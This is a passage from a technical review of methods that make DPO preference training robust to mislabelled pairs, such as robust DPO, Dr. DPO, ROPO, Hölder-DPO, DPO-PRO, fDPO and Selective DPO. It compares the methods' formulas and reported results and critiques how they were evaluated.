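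These conditions were ideal, though, because the flips were random, the method was given their rate, and the preferences were clear. At ε = 0.4, robust DPO gives every pair a weight between 2 and 3, so it hardly distinguishes pairs that the policy has learnt from those it hasn't. This is close to the unweighted method that made Rafailov and colleagues' summariser repeat "when". The reward here measures only sentiment, so it might not reveal such damage.

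On Anthropic HH without added noise, DPO raised Llama-2-7B's win rate by 45.8% over the fine-tuned model, conservative DPO by 39.2% and robust DPO by 51.2%. GPT-4 was the judge, and conservative and robust DPO both used ε = 0.1.

### From one flip rate to a weight for each pair

An assumed flip rate can also say something about individual pairs. If flips are random, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular label is correct:

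(1 − ε) · σ(m) / [(1 − ε) · σ(m) + ε · σ(−m)].

With ε = 0.1, the probability that a label is correct is 98.5% at a margin of 2, 55% at −2 and 2% at −6. *RE-PO* builds on this idea by using expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting the model, to infer how likely each label is to be correct.

Dr. DPO reaches a similar result without ε. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, who also developed β-DPO, replace the average loss with

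−β′ · log(average of exp(−ℓ(m)/β′)).

The gradient of this expression multiplies each pair's usual DPO weight by exp(−ℓ(m)/β′), divided by the average of that quantity, so pairs with a higher loss count for less. A very large β′ gives plain DPO, while a small β′ gives almost no weight to the pairs with the highest losses. Wu and colleagues recommend β′ = 1 as a default.

With β′ = 1, exp(−ℓ(m)) equals σ(m). If a batch contains a correctly labeled pair at a margin of 2 and a flipped pair at −2, their shares are 0.88 and 0.12. DPO's weights are 0.12 and 0.88, so the products are 0.105 each and the two pairs have equal influence. If 10% of labels are wrong, the flipped pairs have 10% of the influence at these margins, compared with 45% under DPO.

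In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic HH with up to 40% of the labels flipped. They measured the win rate by having GPT-4 compare the model's answers with the dataset's chosen responses.

| Flip rate | DPO, held-out accuracy | Dr. DPO, held-out accuracy | DPO, win rate | Dr. DPO, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6% | 66.2% | 54.4% | 56.7% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 65.4% | – | – |
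| 20% | 61.3% | 64.2% | – | – |
| 30% | 58.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| 40% | 55.2% | 58.8% | 49.0% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO has the higher accuracy in every row, but its accuracy falls almost as far as DPO's, by 7.4 points compared with 8.4. Most of the lead exists before any labels are flipped. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors in the original labels, which is plausible for this dataset. The win rates are harder to believe because Dr. DPO's rises by five points when 40% of the labels are flipped, and a noise correction should not make a model perform better when it is trained on worse data. The 12.7-point lead at 40% therefore probably overstates the benefit.

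### Why some losses don't need the flip rate

ROPO adds a second term to the DPO loss:

4α/(1 + α)² · [ℓ(m) + α · σ(−m)],

where Liang and colleagues use α = 14. The factor in front only sets the scale. The new term, σ(−m), is the probability that the policy's implicit rewards assign to the opposite label. It never exceeds 1, so a single bad pair can't dominate it.

Random flips also leave the minimum of this term where it was. Since σ(−m) + σ(m) = 1, its average over correct and flipped versions of a pair is

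(1 − ε) · σ(−m) + ε · σ(m) = ε + (1 − 2ε) · σ(−m).

For any flip rate below one half, the result is the clean term, scaled down and shifted by a constant, so the same policy is best with and without the noise. Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 also has this property when it averages over the whole dataset, because maximizing the average of σ(m) is the same as minimizing the average of σ(−m).

Hölder-DPO, which *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* introduced in 2025, arrives at such a loss from another direction. Minimising the DPO loss amounts to minimising a KL divergence between the labels and the policy's predictions, and KL is very sensitive to outliers. The paper substitutes a divergence from robust statistics, which gives each pair the loss

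−(1 + γ) · σ(m)^γ + γ · σ(m)^(1+γ).

At the default γ = 2, the losses for the two possible labellings of a pair always add up to −1, so the argument about flips applies here too. The loss is also redescending, unlike the DPO and IPO losses.

The next table compares how strongly one preference pair influences training under each loss. Values are comparable only within a column because the losses have different scales. The Dr. DPO figures omit the division by the batch average.

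| Margin | DPO | Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | ROPO, α = 14 | Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.396 | 0.066 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.996 | 0.375 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.585 | 0.066 |
| −6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.257 | below 0.001 |

ROPO's pull levels off at about a quarter of its maximum because the loss still contains the DPO term. The table conflicts with the Hölder-DPO paper, which lists Dr. DPO among the losses whose pull does not fade for outliers. According to the gradient Wu and colleagues derive, Dr. DPO's pull does fade, as long as the batch contains other pairs with lower losses.

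These losses don't need ε, but they treat real disagreement as noise. If 60% of people prefer a response, σ(−m) is lowest when the policy treats the preference as certain. Liang and colleagues prove this and keep some of the DPO loss partly because a softer optimum could protect minority views. The protection is weak at α = 14, because the combined loss still turns a 60% preference into one of about 88%. Robust DPO with the correct ε would leave it at 60%.

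### How ROPO and Hölder-DPO performed

ROPO also removes pairs. It alternates between training and filtering, and each filtering step drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. To keep the prompts from the dropped pairs, it samples new responses from the model, pairs them with the stored ones and marks the stored response as better. It then adds the candidate pair with the lowest loss.

Liang and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the labels in three datasets. They also added the parts of ROPO one at a time when training Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. The win rates come from an older version of AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares answers with those of text-davinci-003, a much weaker baseline than GPT-4 Turbo.

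| Method | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| ROPO, loss only | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| ROPO, loss and filter | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| ROPO, complete | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

With 40% of labels flipped, ROPO gains 5 points over DPO, and 3.6 of those come from the new loss. Filtering adds less than the loss at both noise levels in this table, although Liang and colleagues call it the most effective part. With no added noise, the loss lowers performance by 1.4 points, and the complete method beats DPO only because of the new pairs.

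Across all three datasets and two models, ROPO's win rate fell by at most 3.4 points when the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 40%, while DPO's fell by 4 to 22 points. ROPO's leads were largest on summarising Reddit posts, where Mistral scored 79.0% with ROPO and 63.0% with DPO before any labels were flipped. Wrong labels in the original data may explain part of that 16-point gap. But ROPO also trains on fresh responses from the model, which could help even if every label were correct.

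The largest models in the Hölder-DPO experiments were Ministral-8B and NeMo-12B. Both were trained on OASST1, which has 18,000 messages in 35 languages, with 40% of the labels flipped. With GPT-4 as the judge, Hölder-DPO had win rates of 63.1% and 64.7%, compared with 58.0% and 60.2% for DPO. To save memory, the models were compressed and only small added sets of weights were trained, so full training might give different results.

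Hölder-DPO also estimates the flip rate from the trained model. On film reviews with 40% flips, the default γ = 2 gave an estimate of 24%. Raising γ to 6 gave 41% and a slightly higher reward, but choosing that value required knowing the true flip rate. The estimate was accurate up to a flip rate of 20%.

### DPO-PRO and the worst plausible preference

Several votes, repeated queries to a judge model or a reward model's scores can replace a pair's single label with a preference probability q, but q may be wrong too. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, train against the worst probability p close to q. Their method, DPO-PRO, allows every p that satisfies

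(p − q)² ≤ ρ · q(1 − q),

where ρ sets how much error to expect. The loss is linear in p, so the worst case lies at an end of the permitted range and needs no search. If the policy favors the first response, the worst case is

p = q − √(ρ · q(1 − q)),

or zero if this is negative. If the policy favors the second response, the minus sign becomes a plus and the limit is one. Training then uses p · ℓ(m) + (1 − p) · ℓ(−m), with p recomputed at every step.

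In effect, this adds a penalty on the size of the margin, and the penalty is largest for uncertain preferences. The table shows the best margins for ρ = 0.1.

| Estimated preference q | Best margin without the correction | Worst-case p | Best margin in DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 45% | 0 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 67% | 0.72 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 88% | 2.00 |

For any preference weaker than about 65%, the best margin is exactly zero. DPO-PRO therefore stops widening the margin on near-ties, which suits a dataset full of them. However, it can do this only if q carries some information. When the dataset has one label per pair, q is 0 or 1, the permitted range shrinks to a point and the method reduces to plain DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing such labels with 1 − ε and ε, but then every pair gets the same penalty. For ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, a pair that the policy ranks the same way as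 its label gets the conservative DPO loss with a flip rate of about 0.2.

Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO by training Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback. They used a reward model to supply the true preference probabilities, q, and added noise at level α by replacing q with (1 − α)q + α(1 − q). The same reward model then compared each of the trained model's answers with the dataset's chosen response.

| Method | No noise | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
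|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3% | 27.7% | 23.2% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO leads at all noise levels on this measure, but DPO is ahead of every version at α = 0.3. DPO-PRO's lead at α = 0.6 is weak evidence of robustness. The training data at that level favor the worse response on average, so a method that simply learned less from them would also be harmed less. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, DPO-PRO led only at α = 0.6.

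In a second task, Llama 3 8B wrote reward functions for a programme that allocates health workers' phone calls to expectant and new mothers. DPO-PRO's win rate rose from 35.3% without noise to 63.9% at α = 0.3, while DPO's fell from 55.0% to 45.0%. DPO-PRO's win rate nearly doubled when the labels got worse, which suggests that the measurement is unreliable, as with Dr. DPO.

### When the worst case covers the whole dataset

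DPO-PRO varies only the preference, while WDPO and KLDPO guard against changes in the prompts, responses and preferences. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025) designed them for cases where a model's users have different preferences from the people who labelled its training data. Both methods minimise the largest average DPO loss over all data distributions within some distance of the observed one. KLDPO measures this distance with KL divergence, so its worst case reweights the existing pairs. WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move between examples and how far, so its worst case can also contain altered examples.

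KLDPO's reweighting is risky when labels are wrong, because it gives more weight to high-loss pairs. The worst-case distribution within a KL ball gives each pair a weight proportional to exp(ℓ(m)/τ), where τ depends on the size of the ball. With τ = 1, a pair at a margin of 2 gets a share of 0.12 and one at −2 gets 0.88, the exact reverse of Dr. DPO. After multiplying by DPO's own weights, the second pair has 55 times the weight of the first. This is the desired effect if the high-loss pair comes from an underrepresented group of users, but it magnifies the error if the pair is mislabelled.

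Dr. DPO's formula picks the nearby distribution under which the labels are most likely, which is the best case for the loss. This difference is easy to miss from the names, because Wu and colleagues also present Dr. DPO as distributionally robust optimisation against a worst case.

Xu and colleagues therefore tested how well the methods handle changed preferences. They trained Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters on prompts from HelpSteer2, took the preferences from a reward model and evaluated the policies on other reward objectives. They report that WDPO and KLDPO consistently beat DPO in these tests, but this is little evidence of how the methods handle flipped labels. The guarantee for WDPO and KLDPO with log-linear policies is also weaker than that of robust DPO. The error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes 16 times as many pairs,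 compared with four times as many for robust DPO.

Kim and colleagues object that guarding against every possible change makes a method too cautious, since the worst case may put weight on prompts or responses that rarely occur. They also object that the exact problem is usually too hard to solve. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the transport cost in WDPO may not match what people consider similar. *TPO* (2026) separates the sources of change. For the preference part, it keeps the two responses fixed and varies only the label, which adds a one-sided penalty that stops the margin from growing without limit.

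### Does a high loss mean a wrong label?

A common objection to Dr. DPO, ROPO and Hölder-DPO is that a pair can have a high loss because it is hard rather than mislabeled. The model may have the most to learn from a hard pair with a correct label, and giving that pair less weight makes the model less likely to correct its existing mistakes.

Training starts with every margin at zero, which partly resolves this, because no pair looks mislabeled at first. A pair that the model fails to learn stays near zero, where the gradient is largest for Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO and close to its largest for ROPO. A pair reaches a margin of −2 only if it conflicts with what the model has learned from the others. A high loss therefore indicates an unusual label, which is better evidence of an error than difficulty alone.

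An unusual label can still be right, so a filter that drops high-loss pairs can remove correct labels. When Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on TL;DR, flipped pairs made up 60% of the fifth with the highest ROPO loss, compared with only 34% with the DPO loss. The ROPO filter would therefore have dropped two unflipped pairs for every three flipped ones, though some of the unflipped pairs were probably mislabelled already, since *RLTHF* estimated 20% noise in this dataset. Liang and colleagues also worry about losing important prompts, such as one meant to reduce occupational discrimination, so ROPO builds new pairs for the prompts it drops. But a new pair restores only the prompt, so if the original label was a correct exception, the model can no longer learn from it.

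Hölder-DPO looks more precise. With 40% of the film-review labels flipped and γ = 2, 93% of the pairs it flagged were really flipped. Its estimated flip rate was 24%, so it found about 55% of the flipped pairs and wrongly flagged about 3% of the correct ones. Removing the pairs it flagged in Anthropic HH also improved every method in the comparison, which would be unlikely if most of those pairs had been valuable.

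However, the film-review test was easy because the Hölder-DPO experiment, like that of Chowdhury and colleagues, kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward, which removed most of the hard pairs. The theory similarly assumes that a model trained on clean data would assign flipped labels a probability near zero. This assumption fails for a pair on which people split 60 to 40, because even a perfect model would assign the less popular label a probability of 40%.

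Robust DPO avoids the objection because it doesn't assess individual pairs, but all these methods are vulnerable to systematic errors. If many labels wrongly favor the longer answer, the correct labels that favor shorter answers end up with the high losses, and Dr. DPO, ROPO and Hölder-DPO reduce their influence. Robust DPO's proof assumes that labels are flipped at random, and when the errors share a bias, the method's correction strengthens whatever most of the labels favor.

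## Does filtering the preference pairs help?

The corrected losses keep doubtful pairs in the dataset but limit their influence, whereas a filter removes them. A filter can also remove pairs that have a correct label but a poor chosen response. However, filters use different criteria, and some keep the pairs that others remove.

### fDPO: dropping pairs that the policy can beat

Filtered DPO (fDPO) compares each chosen response with the model's own answer to the same prompt. In *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) first train a small reward model on the preference pairs. Before each epoch, the policy generates one new answer to every remaining prompt, and the reward model scores this answer and the chosen response. If the new answer scores higher, fDPO permanently drops the pair. The policy then trains for one epoch of ordinary DPO on the remaining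 pairs, without training on the new answers.

Comparing a chosen response with a single random answer is a crude test, but repeating the comparison with new answers makes it more precise. Suppose the policy never improves, the reward model makes no mistakes, and the chosen response is the best of n answers from the same policy. The chosen response then beats all k new answers with probability n/(n + k), because each of the n + k answers is equally likely to be the best.

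| Chosen response | Survives one test | Survives eight tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 67% | 20% |
| Best of 16 | 94% | 67% |

If half the pairs initially have a best-of-16 response, that share rises to 59% after one test and to 77% after eight. In practice the policy improves during training, so the test also gets stricter.

Morimura and colleagues tried dropping a pair only if the new answer won by some margin. This kept more good pairs but also more poor ones, and the trained model got worse. Sampling the new answers less randomly didn't help either.

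### Why poor chosen responses might do more harm

fDPO ignores the quality of the rejected response. According to Morimura and colleagues, rejecting a good response does little damage, because the model still has many other good ways to answer. Choosing a poor response is worse. Training raises its probability at the expense of better ones.

They support this with a calculation that assumes the gradients of the two log-probabilities have the same length and are at right angles. Under these assumptions, one DPO step raises log π(y_w|x) by as much as it lowers log π(y_l|x), so the probability of the more likely response changes more in absolute terms. For example, if the chosen response has a probability of 4% and the rejected one 1%, a change of 0.1 in each log-probability adds about 0.4 percentage points to the first and subtracts about 0.1 points from the second. Both assumptions roughly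 held for 120 pairs of GPT-2 Large responses to one prompt.

The calculation gives the opposite result when the rejected response is more likely than the chosen one. This is common, as Yang and colleagues found in UltraFeedback. The right-angle assumption also fails when the two responses are similar, which is when likelihood displacement tends to make the chosen response less likely. The claim may still be right, but it needs experiments that vary the two responses separately.

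### What fDPO gains

The first tests used AlpacaFarm prompts and Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The chosen response was the better of two answers from the fine-tuned model in the low-quality data, and the best of 16 in the high-quality data. On an equal mixture of the two, fDPO with the larger model matched plain DPO on high-quality data alone. Even on low-quality data alone, fDPO improved the smaller model's result by 4.1%, with a standard error of 1.9.

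However, the same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the trained models, so these results show only that fDPO scored better under that model. The filter used a separate, smaller reward model.

The tests on Anthropic HH used different judges. To simulate a project with few good human-written responses, Morimura and colleagues kept some of the original responses and replaced the rest with responses from a fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B. The table shows the share of prompts on which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's response to the fine-tuned model's, averaged over three runs.

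| Data | Original responses | DPO | fDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 25% | 54.3% | 62.8% |
| Helpfulness | 50% | 57.5% | 60.2% |
| Harmlessness | 25% | 89.1% | 94.4% |
| Harmlessness | 50% | 85.6% | 95.5% |

fDPO leads in every row. On helpfulness, the lead shrinks from 8.5 points to 2.7 when the data contain more original responses, as one would expect if the method works by weeding out poor ones. But the lead on harmlessness grows from 5.3 to 9.9, which this explanation doesn't predict. In a small blind test, two people preferred fDPO's answers to DPO's in 66% of their judgements on helpfulness and 60% on harmlessness, with 100 judgements for each.

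fDPO ran for up to twice as many epochs as DPO on both datasets. This didn't mean more training overall, because the dataset kept shrinking. On Anthropic HH, a run took 2.5 days with fDPO, including the reward model, and 2.8 with DPO. Still, the surviving pairs could appear twice as often as they did in the DPO runs. The experiments also lack a version that filters once, before training, so it is unclear how much the repeated testing contributes. No model had more than 2.8 billion parameters.

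### Selective DPO: dropping the hardest pairs

Selective DPO filters only once and needs no reward model. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that some pairs are too difficult for a given model and that training on them makes it worse. They first checked that difficulty is stable. For 300 test pairs, they recorded the training step after which the margin stayed above 0.4. The learning order was similar across ten runs with different training data, and across four models.

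Tracking every pair at every step would take too much compute, so Selective DPO uses each pair's loss under models that were not trained on it. It splits the dataset in half at random, trains a model with DPO on each half and computes the loss of every pair under the model trained on the other half. It does this for three different splits, which gives six models and three losses per pair. It then averages each pair's losses, keeps the half of the dataset with the lowest averages and trains the final model on it, from easy to hard.

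The table compares Selective DPO with other methods on UltraFeedback. The method in the second row flips labels that conflict with the reward model ArmoRM's scores. WPO is another variant that weights the pairs.

| Method | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 18.2 | 15.9 |
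| DPO, suspect labels flipped | 15.4 | 10.9 | 19.1 | 16.2 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 16.6 | 22.0 | 23.4 |
| WPO | 24.4 | 16.7 | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| Selective DPO | 27.1 | 17.0 | 24.9 | 24.1 |

Selective DPO improves on DPO by a large margin, 7 to 12 points on AlpacaEval 2, but the comparison isn't quite even. Gao and colleagues tuned the learning rate for Selective DPO but took the DPO scores from an earlier paper. They also chose to keep 50% of the pairs after looking at results on the AlpacaEval prompts, though with ArmoRM as the judge.

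A second experiment is more convincing. They tuned the learning rate for plain DPO and used the same rate for the filtered data. Dropping the hard pairs still helped all four models on both datasets. Shuffling the easy pairs gave similar results to sorting them, so the benefit comes from dropping the hard pairs rather than from sorting the easy ones.

### Too difficult or mislabelled?

Gao and colleagues attribute the harm to limited model capacity. If that is right, larger models should handle more of the hard pairs, and they did. Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters performed best when trained on the easiest 64%, 71% and 81% of the data, respectively.

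To rule out wrong labels as the cause, they flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, but this didn't prevent the decline. If 40% of those labels were wrong, flipping all of them would leave 60% wrong. The result therefore shows that most of the labels were probably right, but a large minority could still have been wrong. Flipping only the labels that ArmoRM disputed is a better test, and the gain of less than one point on AlpacaEval 2 suggests that wrong labels are not the whole problem.

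Examples from the smaller dataset suggest that the harder pairs include both demanding tasks and labelling errors. In the three easiest pairs, a short, correct answer is preferred to babyish chatter full of giggles. Pairs near the 60th percentile have correct labels but require skills such as adding very large numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino. Two of the three hardest pairs look mislabelled. In one, the prompt asks for punctuation in a title. The rejected response supplies it, while the chosen one adds a long description of a ferry route. A model that has learned from other pairs to prefer short answers will have a high loss on this pair.

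The hardest pairs seem to include both wrong labels and difficult tasks. Filtering by loss removes both, although a stronger model could learn from the difficult tasks.

### Keeping the small gaps instead

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite. They compute the margin of every pair using a model that has already had preference training and its checkpoint from before that training. They then train a different model on the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins.

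They argue that, among pairs the model ranks as labelled, those with the smallest margins give the strongest gradients. The model is also least certain about these pairs, so their labels should carry the most information.

This doesn't carry over well to the model trained on the selected pairs, where all pairs start with equal weight regardless of the margins the selecting model gave them.

The rule also ranks pairs by signed margin rather than absolute margin, so it selects negative margins first. If the selecting model scores the rejected response higher in 25% of the pairs, then the selected 10% will all be such pairs. Qi and colleagues call negative margins undesirable, and their gradient argument assumes well-labelled data without them, but the selection rule doesn't exclude them.

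Even so, they report that with 10% of the data, their rule beat five other selection methods, and it beat training on the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases. They tested it by training reward models and DPO policies on SHP, UltraFeedback, Skywork and RLHFlow. Keeping 10% to 15% of the data worked best.

A likely explanation for these results is that many of the selected labels are right and the selecting model's margins are poor measures of quality. The results would be very surprising if negative margins reliably indicated wrong labels, especially on SHP, which has one of the highest noise estimates of any preference dataset. In the question about baguettes, for example, the better response was chosen but had a margin of −43.

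### Contradictory pairs in public datasets

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) checks five public preference datasets with a separate reward model, FsfairX. In four of them (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), FsfairX gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Agreement was higher in the fifth, which contains only code.

The share of wrong labels can be lower than 20% to 30%, because the reward model also makes mistakes. Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong and the reward model picks the better response 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to those in the labels. It will then disagree with 26% of the labels, and 69% of those labels will be correct. Dropping every pair where they disagree cuts the share of wrong labels from 10% to 2.7%, but also removes a fifth of the correct labels.

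That trade seems worthwhile. Djuhera and colleagues trained a Llama and a Qwen model on each dataset with and without the disputed pairs. Removing them raised the average over 14 benchmarks in all ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. The gains are small but consistent, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

Keeping only the widest gaps was less successful. The next table shows average scores after training on HelpSteer3, a newer dataset with human labels.

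| Pairs kept | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 51.53 | 58.46 |
| The 40% with the widest score gaps | 50.45 | 57.79 |
| Those whose chosen response scores higher | 52.25 | 58.83 |

Djuhera and colleagues conclude that the direction of the gap is more informative than its size. However, the gap filter also removed 60% of the data, probably far more than the other filter did. The comparison doesn't include a random 40% of the data, which might have scored just as badly.

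They then built a new dataset, UltraMix, from all five. They kept pairs with a clear prompt that wasn't very easy and a chosen response that scored higher than the rejected one. They also dropped the quarter of pairs with the lowest chosen scores from each general dataset, and the lowest 80% from the code dataset. After they removed duplicates and added back some pairs for underrepresented tasks, UltraMix had 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO. Training on UltraMix instead of TuluDPO raised the average score from 53.96 to 56.04 for Llama and from 59.56 to 62.05 for Qwen.

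No single filter explains this success. When Djuhera and colleagues built the mixture with only the filter for contradictory pairs, the Llama model scored 51.74, two points below TuluDPO, even though the same filter had helped on TuluDPO alone. Combining the datasets changes the balance of tasks, which can outweigh the benefit of cleaner labels.

### Why the filtering rules conflict

A pair has a high DPO loss when its margin is small or negative. If the same model measured all the margins, the half of the pairs that Selective DPO keeps would not overlap with the 10% that Qi and colleagues keep. Yet both rules reportedly improve on training with all the data, and both were tested on UltraFeedback. Among other filters, ROPO's drops the pairs with the highest losses, while β-DPO's drops pairs with extremely high or low margins.

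Part of the conflict comes from the margin itself, which can be small or negative for at least three reasons.

| Kind of pair | Effect of training on it | What a second, independent label would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | Widens a difference that hardly matters | Go either way |
| Wrong label | Teaches a mistake | Contradict the first |
| Correct label that the model has not learnt | Corrects a mistake | Confirm the first |

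Keeping pairs with small margins makes sense if most of them are of the last kind. Dropping them makes sense if most are near-ties or errors, or if the model can't learn them anyway. The right rule therefore depends on the dataset, and finding out which case applies is possible with a second label but not from the margin alone. The reward model in the study by Djuhera and colleagues provides such a label with little effort, though it makes errors of its own.

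The two rules also measure the margin with different models. In Selective DPO, a small margin means that a pair conflicts with what the model learned from the rest of the dataset. In the method of Qi and colleagues, the selecting model may have learned its preferences from other data, so a small margin may just mean that the pair covers something unfamiliar to that model.

Different measures of a pair's margin may not agree. When Gao and colleagues divided pairs into easy, medium and difficult groups by their loss, the score gaps from ArmoRM and GPT-4 overlapped heavily between the groups. A filter for small score gaps would therefore remove many pairs that a filter for small implicit margins would keep. Model size also matters. Using three-billion-parameter models to help choose pairs for a seven-billion-parameter model worked, but not as well as using models of the same size.

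A fair test of the two rules would use the same selecting model and target model for both, with subsets of equal size and a random subset for comparison. The random subset is important because a smaller dataset also means fewer training steps and less drift. If the full run trains for too long, almost any subset could look like an improvement.

### Does the quality of the chosen response matter more than the gap?

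Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the two responses in each preference pair separately. They collected five responses to each of about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts and used a reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on different combinations of these responses. Before this training, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.7%.

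| Chosen response always the best | Win rate | Rejected response always the worst | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected: high | 33.6% | Chosen: low | 25.8% |
| Rejected: medium | 34.2% | Chosen: medium | 26.7% |
| Rejected: low | 34.5% | Chosen: high | 30.9% |
| Rejected: worst | 36.5% | Chosen: best | 36.5% |

Changing the chosen response moved the win rate by 10.7 points, and changing the rejected one moved it by only 2.9. This supports fDPO's focus on the chosen response. The pattern was similar on a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, where the win rate moved by 5.7 and 1.7 points, respectively.

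In the right half of the table, improving the chosen response also widens the gap, so Pan and colleagues ran another experiment to separate the two effects. They compared datasets with similar gaps but different chosen responses, and datasets with the same chosen responses but different gaps.

| What changed | Change in reward-model score | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen quality, with a wide gap | 2.17 | 8.7 points |
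| Chosen quality, with a narrow gap | 3.03 | 7.1 points |
| Gap, with the better chosen responses | 1.62 | 1.4 points |
| Gap, with slightly worse chosen responses | 3.17 | 0.8 points |

On this dataset, win rate depended much more on the absolute quality of the chosen response than on the gap. A one-unit increase in chosen quality corresponded to a gain of 2.3 to 4.0 points in win rate, compared with 0.3 to 0.9 points for a one-unit increase in the gap.

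The result may depend on where the responses came from. Most came from other models, so the model being trained could improve just by imitating them. Pan and colleagues tested this with supervised fine-tuning on only the best responses, which reached a win rate of 35.8%, close to DPO's 36.5%. If imitation accounts for nearly all the gain, the quality of the examples should matter most.

The evidence is less clear when a model learns only from its own answers. fDPO's AlpacaFarm tests trained models this way, but the high-quality data had both better chosen responses and a wider gap between chosen and rejected responses (for the larger model, an average of 2.2, compared with 1.2 in the low-quality data). The tests therefore can't separate the two effects.

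The source of the rejected response also mattered more than its score. When Pan and colleagues mixed in 10% of pairs whose rejected response came from the model itself, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor.

They also argue that chosen responses set a ceiling on what DPO can achieve. If the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions, π_w and π_l, the DPO loss is lowest at a policy proportional to

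π_ref(y|x) · [π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x)]^(1/β).

With β = 1 and rejected responses sampled from the reference model, this is π_w, so the policy is as good as the chosen responses. With β = 0.1, however, the ratio is raised to the tenth power. Suppose good answers make up 60% of the chosen responses, 40% of the rejected responses, and 40% of the reference model's responses. The best policy then writes good answers more than 99.9% of the time. Under this formula, the policy can far exceed the average quality of the chosen responses, but it can't produce an answer that never appears among them.

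### What filtering costs

Selecting pairs can take more computation than training on them. Selective DPO trains six helper models on half the data each, which equals three full passes before the final run. fDPO needs a reward model and a new answer to every remaining prompt in each epoch. Using an existing reward model saves some of this work, but Morimura and colleagues note that specialised tasks such as legal argument or mathematics may need their own reward models.

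A filter can also remove whole types of task. After Selective DPO on UltraFeedback, Mistral scored 14.5% on the math test GSM8K, compared with 30.4% after plain DPO and 40.7% before either. Gao and colleagues explain that math problems are often among the hard pairs the method drops, and that the model often gave the right answer in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. The other three models' scores fell much less, or not at all, from their levels before DPO.

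UltraMix had a similar problem. The first version contained 170,000 pairs, and its filters had reduced the share of information-seeking prompts from 38% in TuluDPO to 31%, and the share of reasoning prompts from 9% to 6%. Llama's average score after training on this version was only 0.2 points higher than after training on TuluDPO. Most of UltraMix's final lead over TuluDPO came after Djuhera and colleagues added pairs back, including some with less clearly written prompts.

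Pan and colleagues give a theoretical reason to worry about lost coverage. The DPO loss contains no direct signal to raise the probability of a good response missing from the data. Their theorem that the probability of such a response doesn't change at all is too strong for language models, because related responses share parameters. The experiments on displacement showed that missing responses can gain a great deal of probability, but nothing in the data ensures that the good ones do.

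Filtering also carries the scoring model's biases into the data. If a reward model overrates long answers, fDPO will tend to drop pairs with a short chosen response, and the remaining data will favor long answers even if the original labels did not. Selective DPO uses no reward model but has a related weakness. It raised Mistral's raw win rate by 16.4 points but its length-controlled win rate by only 12.0, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it favors longer responses, possibly because of a bias in the data.

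An outside reward model is not always independent of the data it checks, either. Djuhera and colleagues used FsfairX to check datasets including UltraFeedback, but FsfairX had been trained on UltraFeedback, which is also a source for TuluDPO. fDPO goes further and trains its reward model on the same pairs it will filter. If the labels share a bias, the filter will keep the pairs that fit that bias.

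## Which methods hold up when labels are corrupted on purpose?

Most tests with deliberately wrong labels flip randomly chosen pairs. One 2026 study also flipped labels based on response length, and the ranking of the methods changed.

### Random flips and flips tied to length

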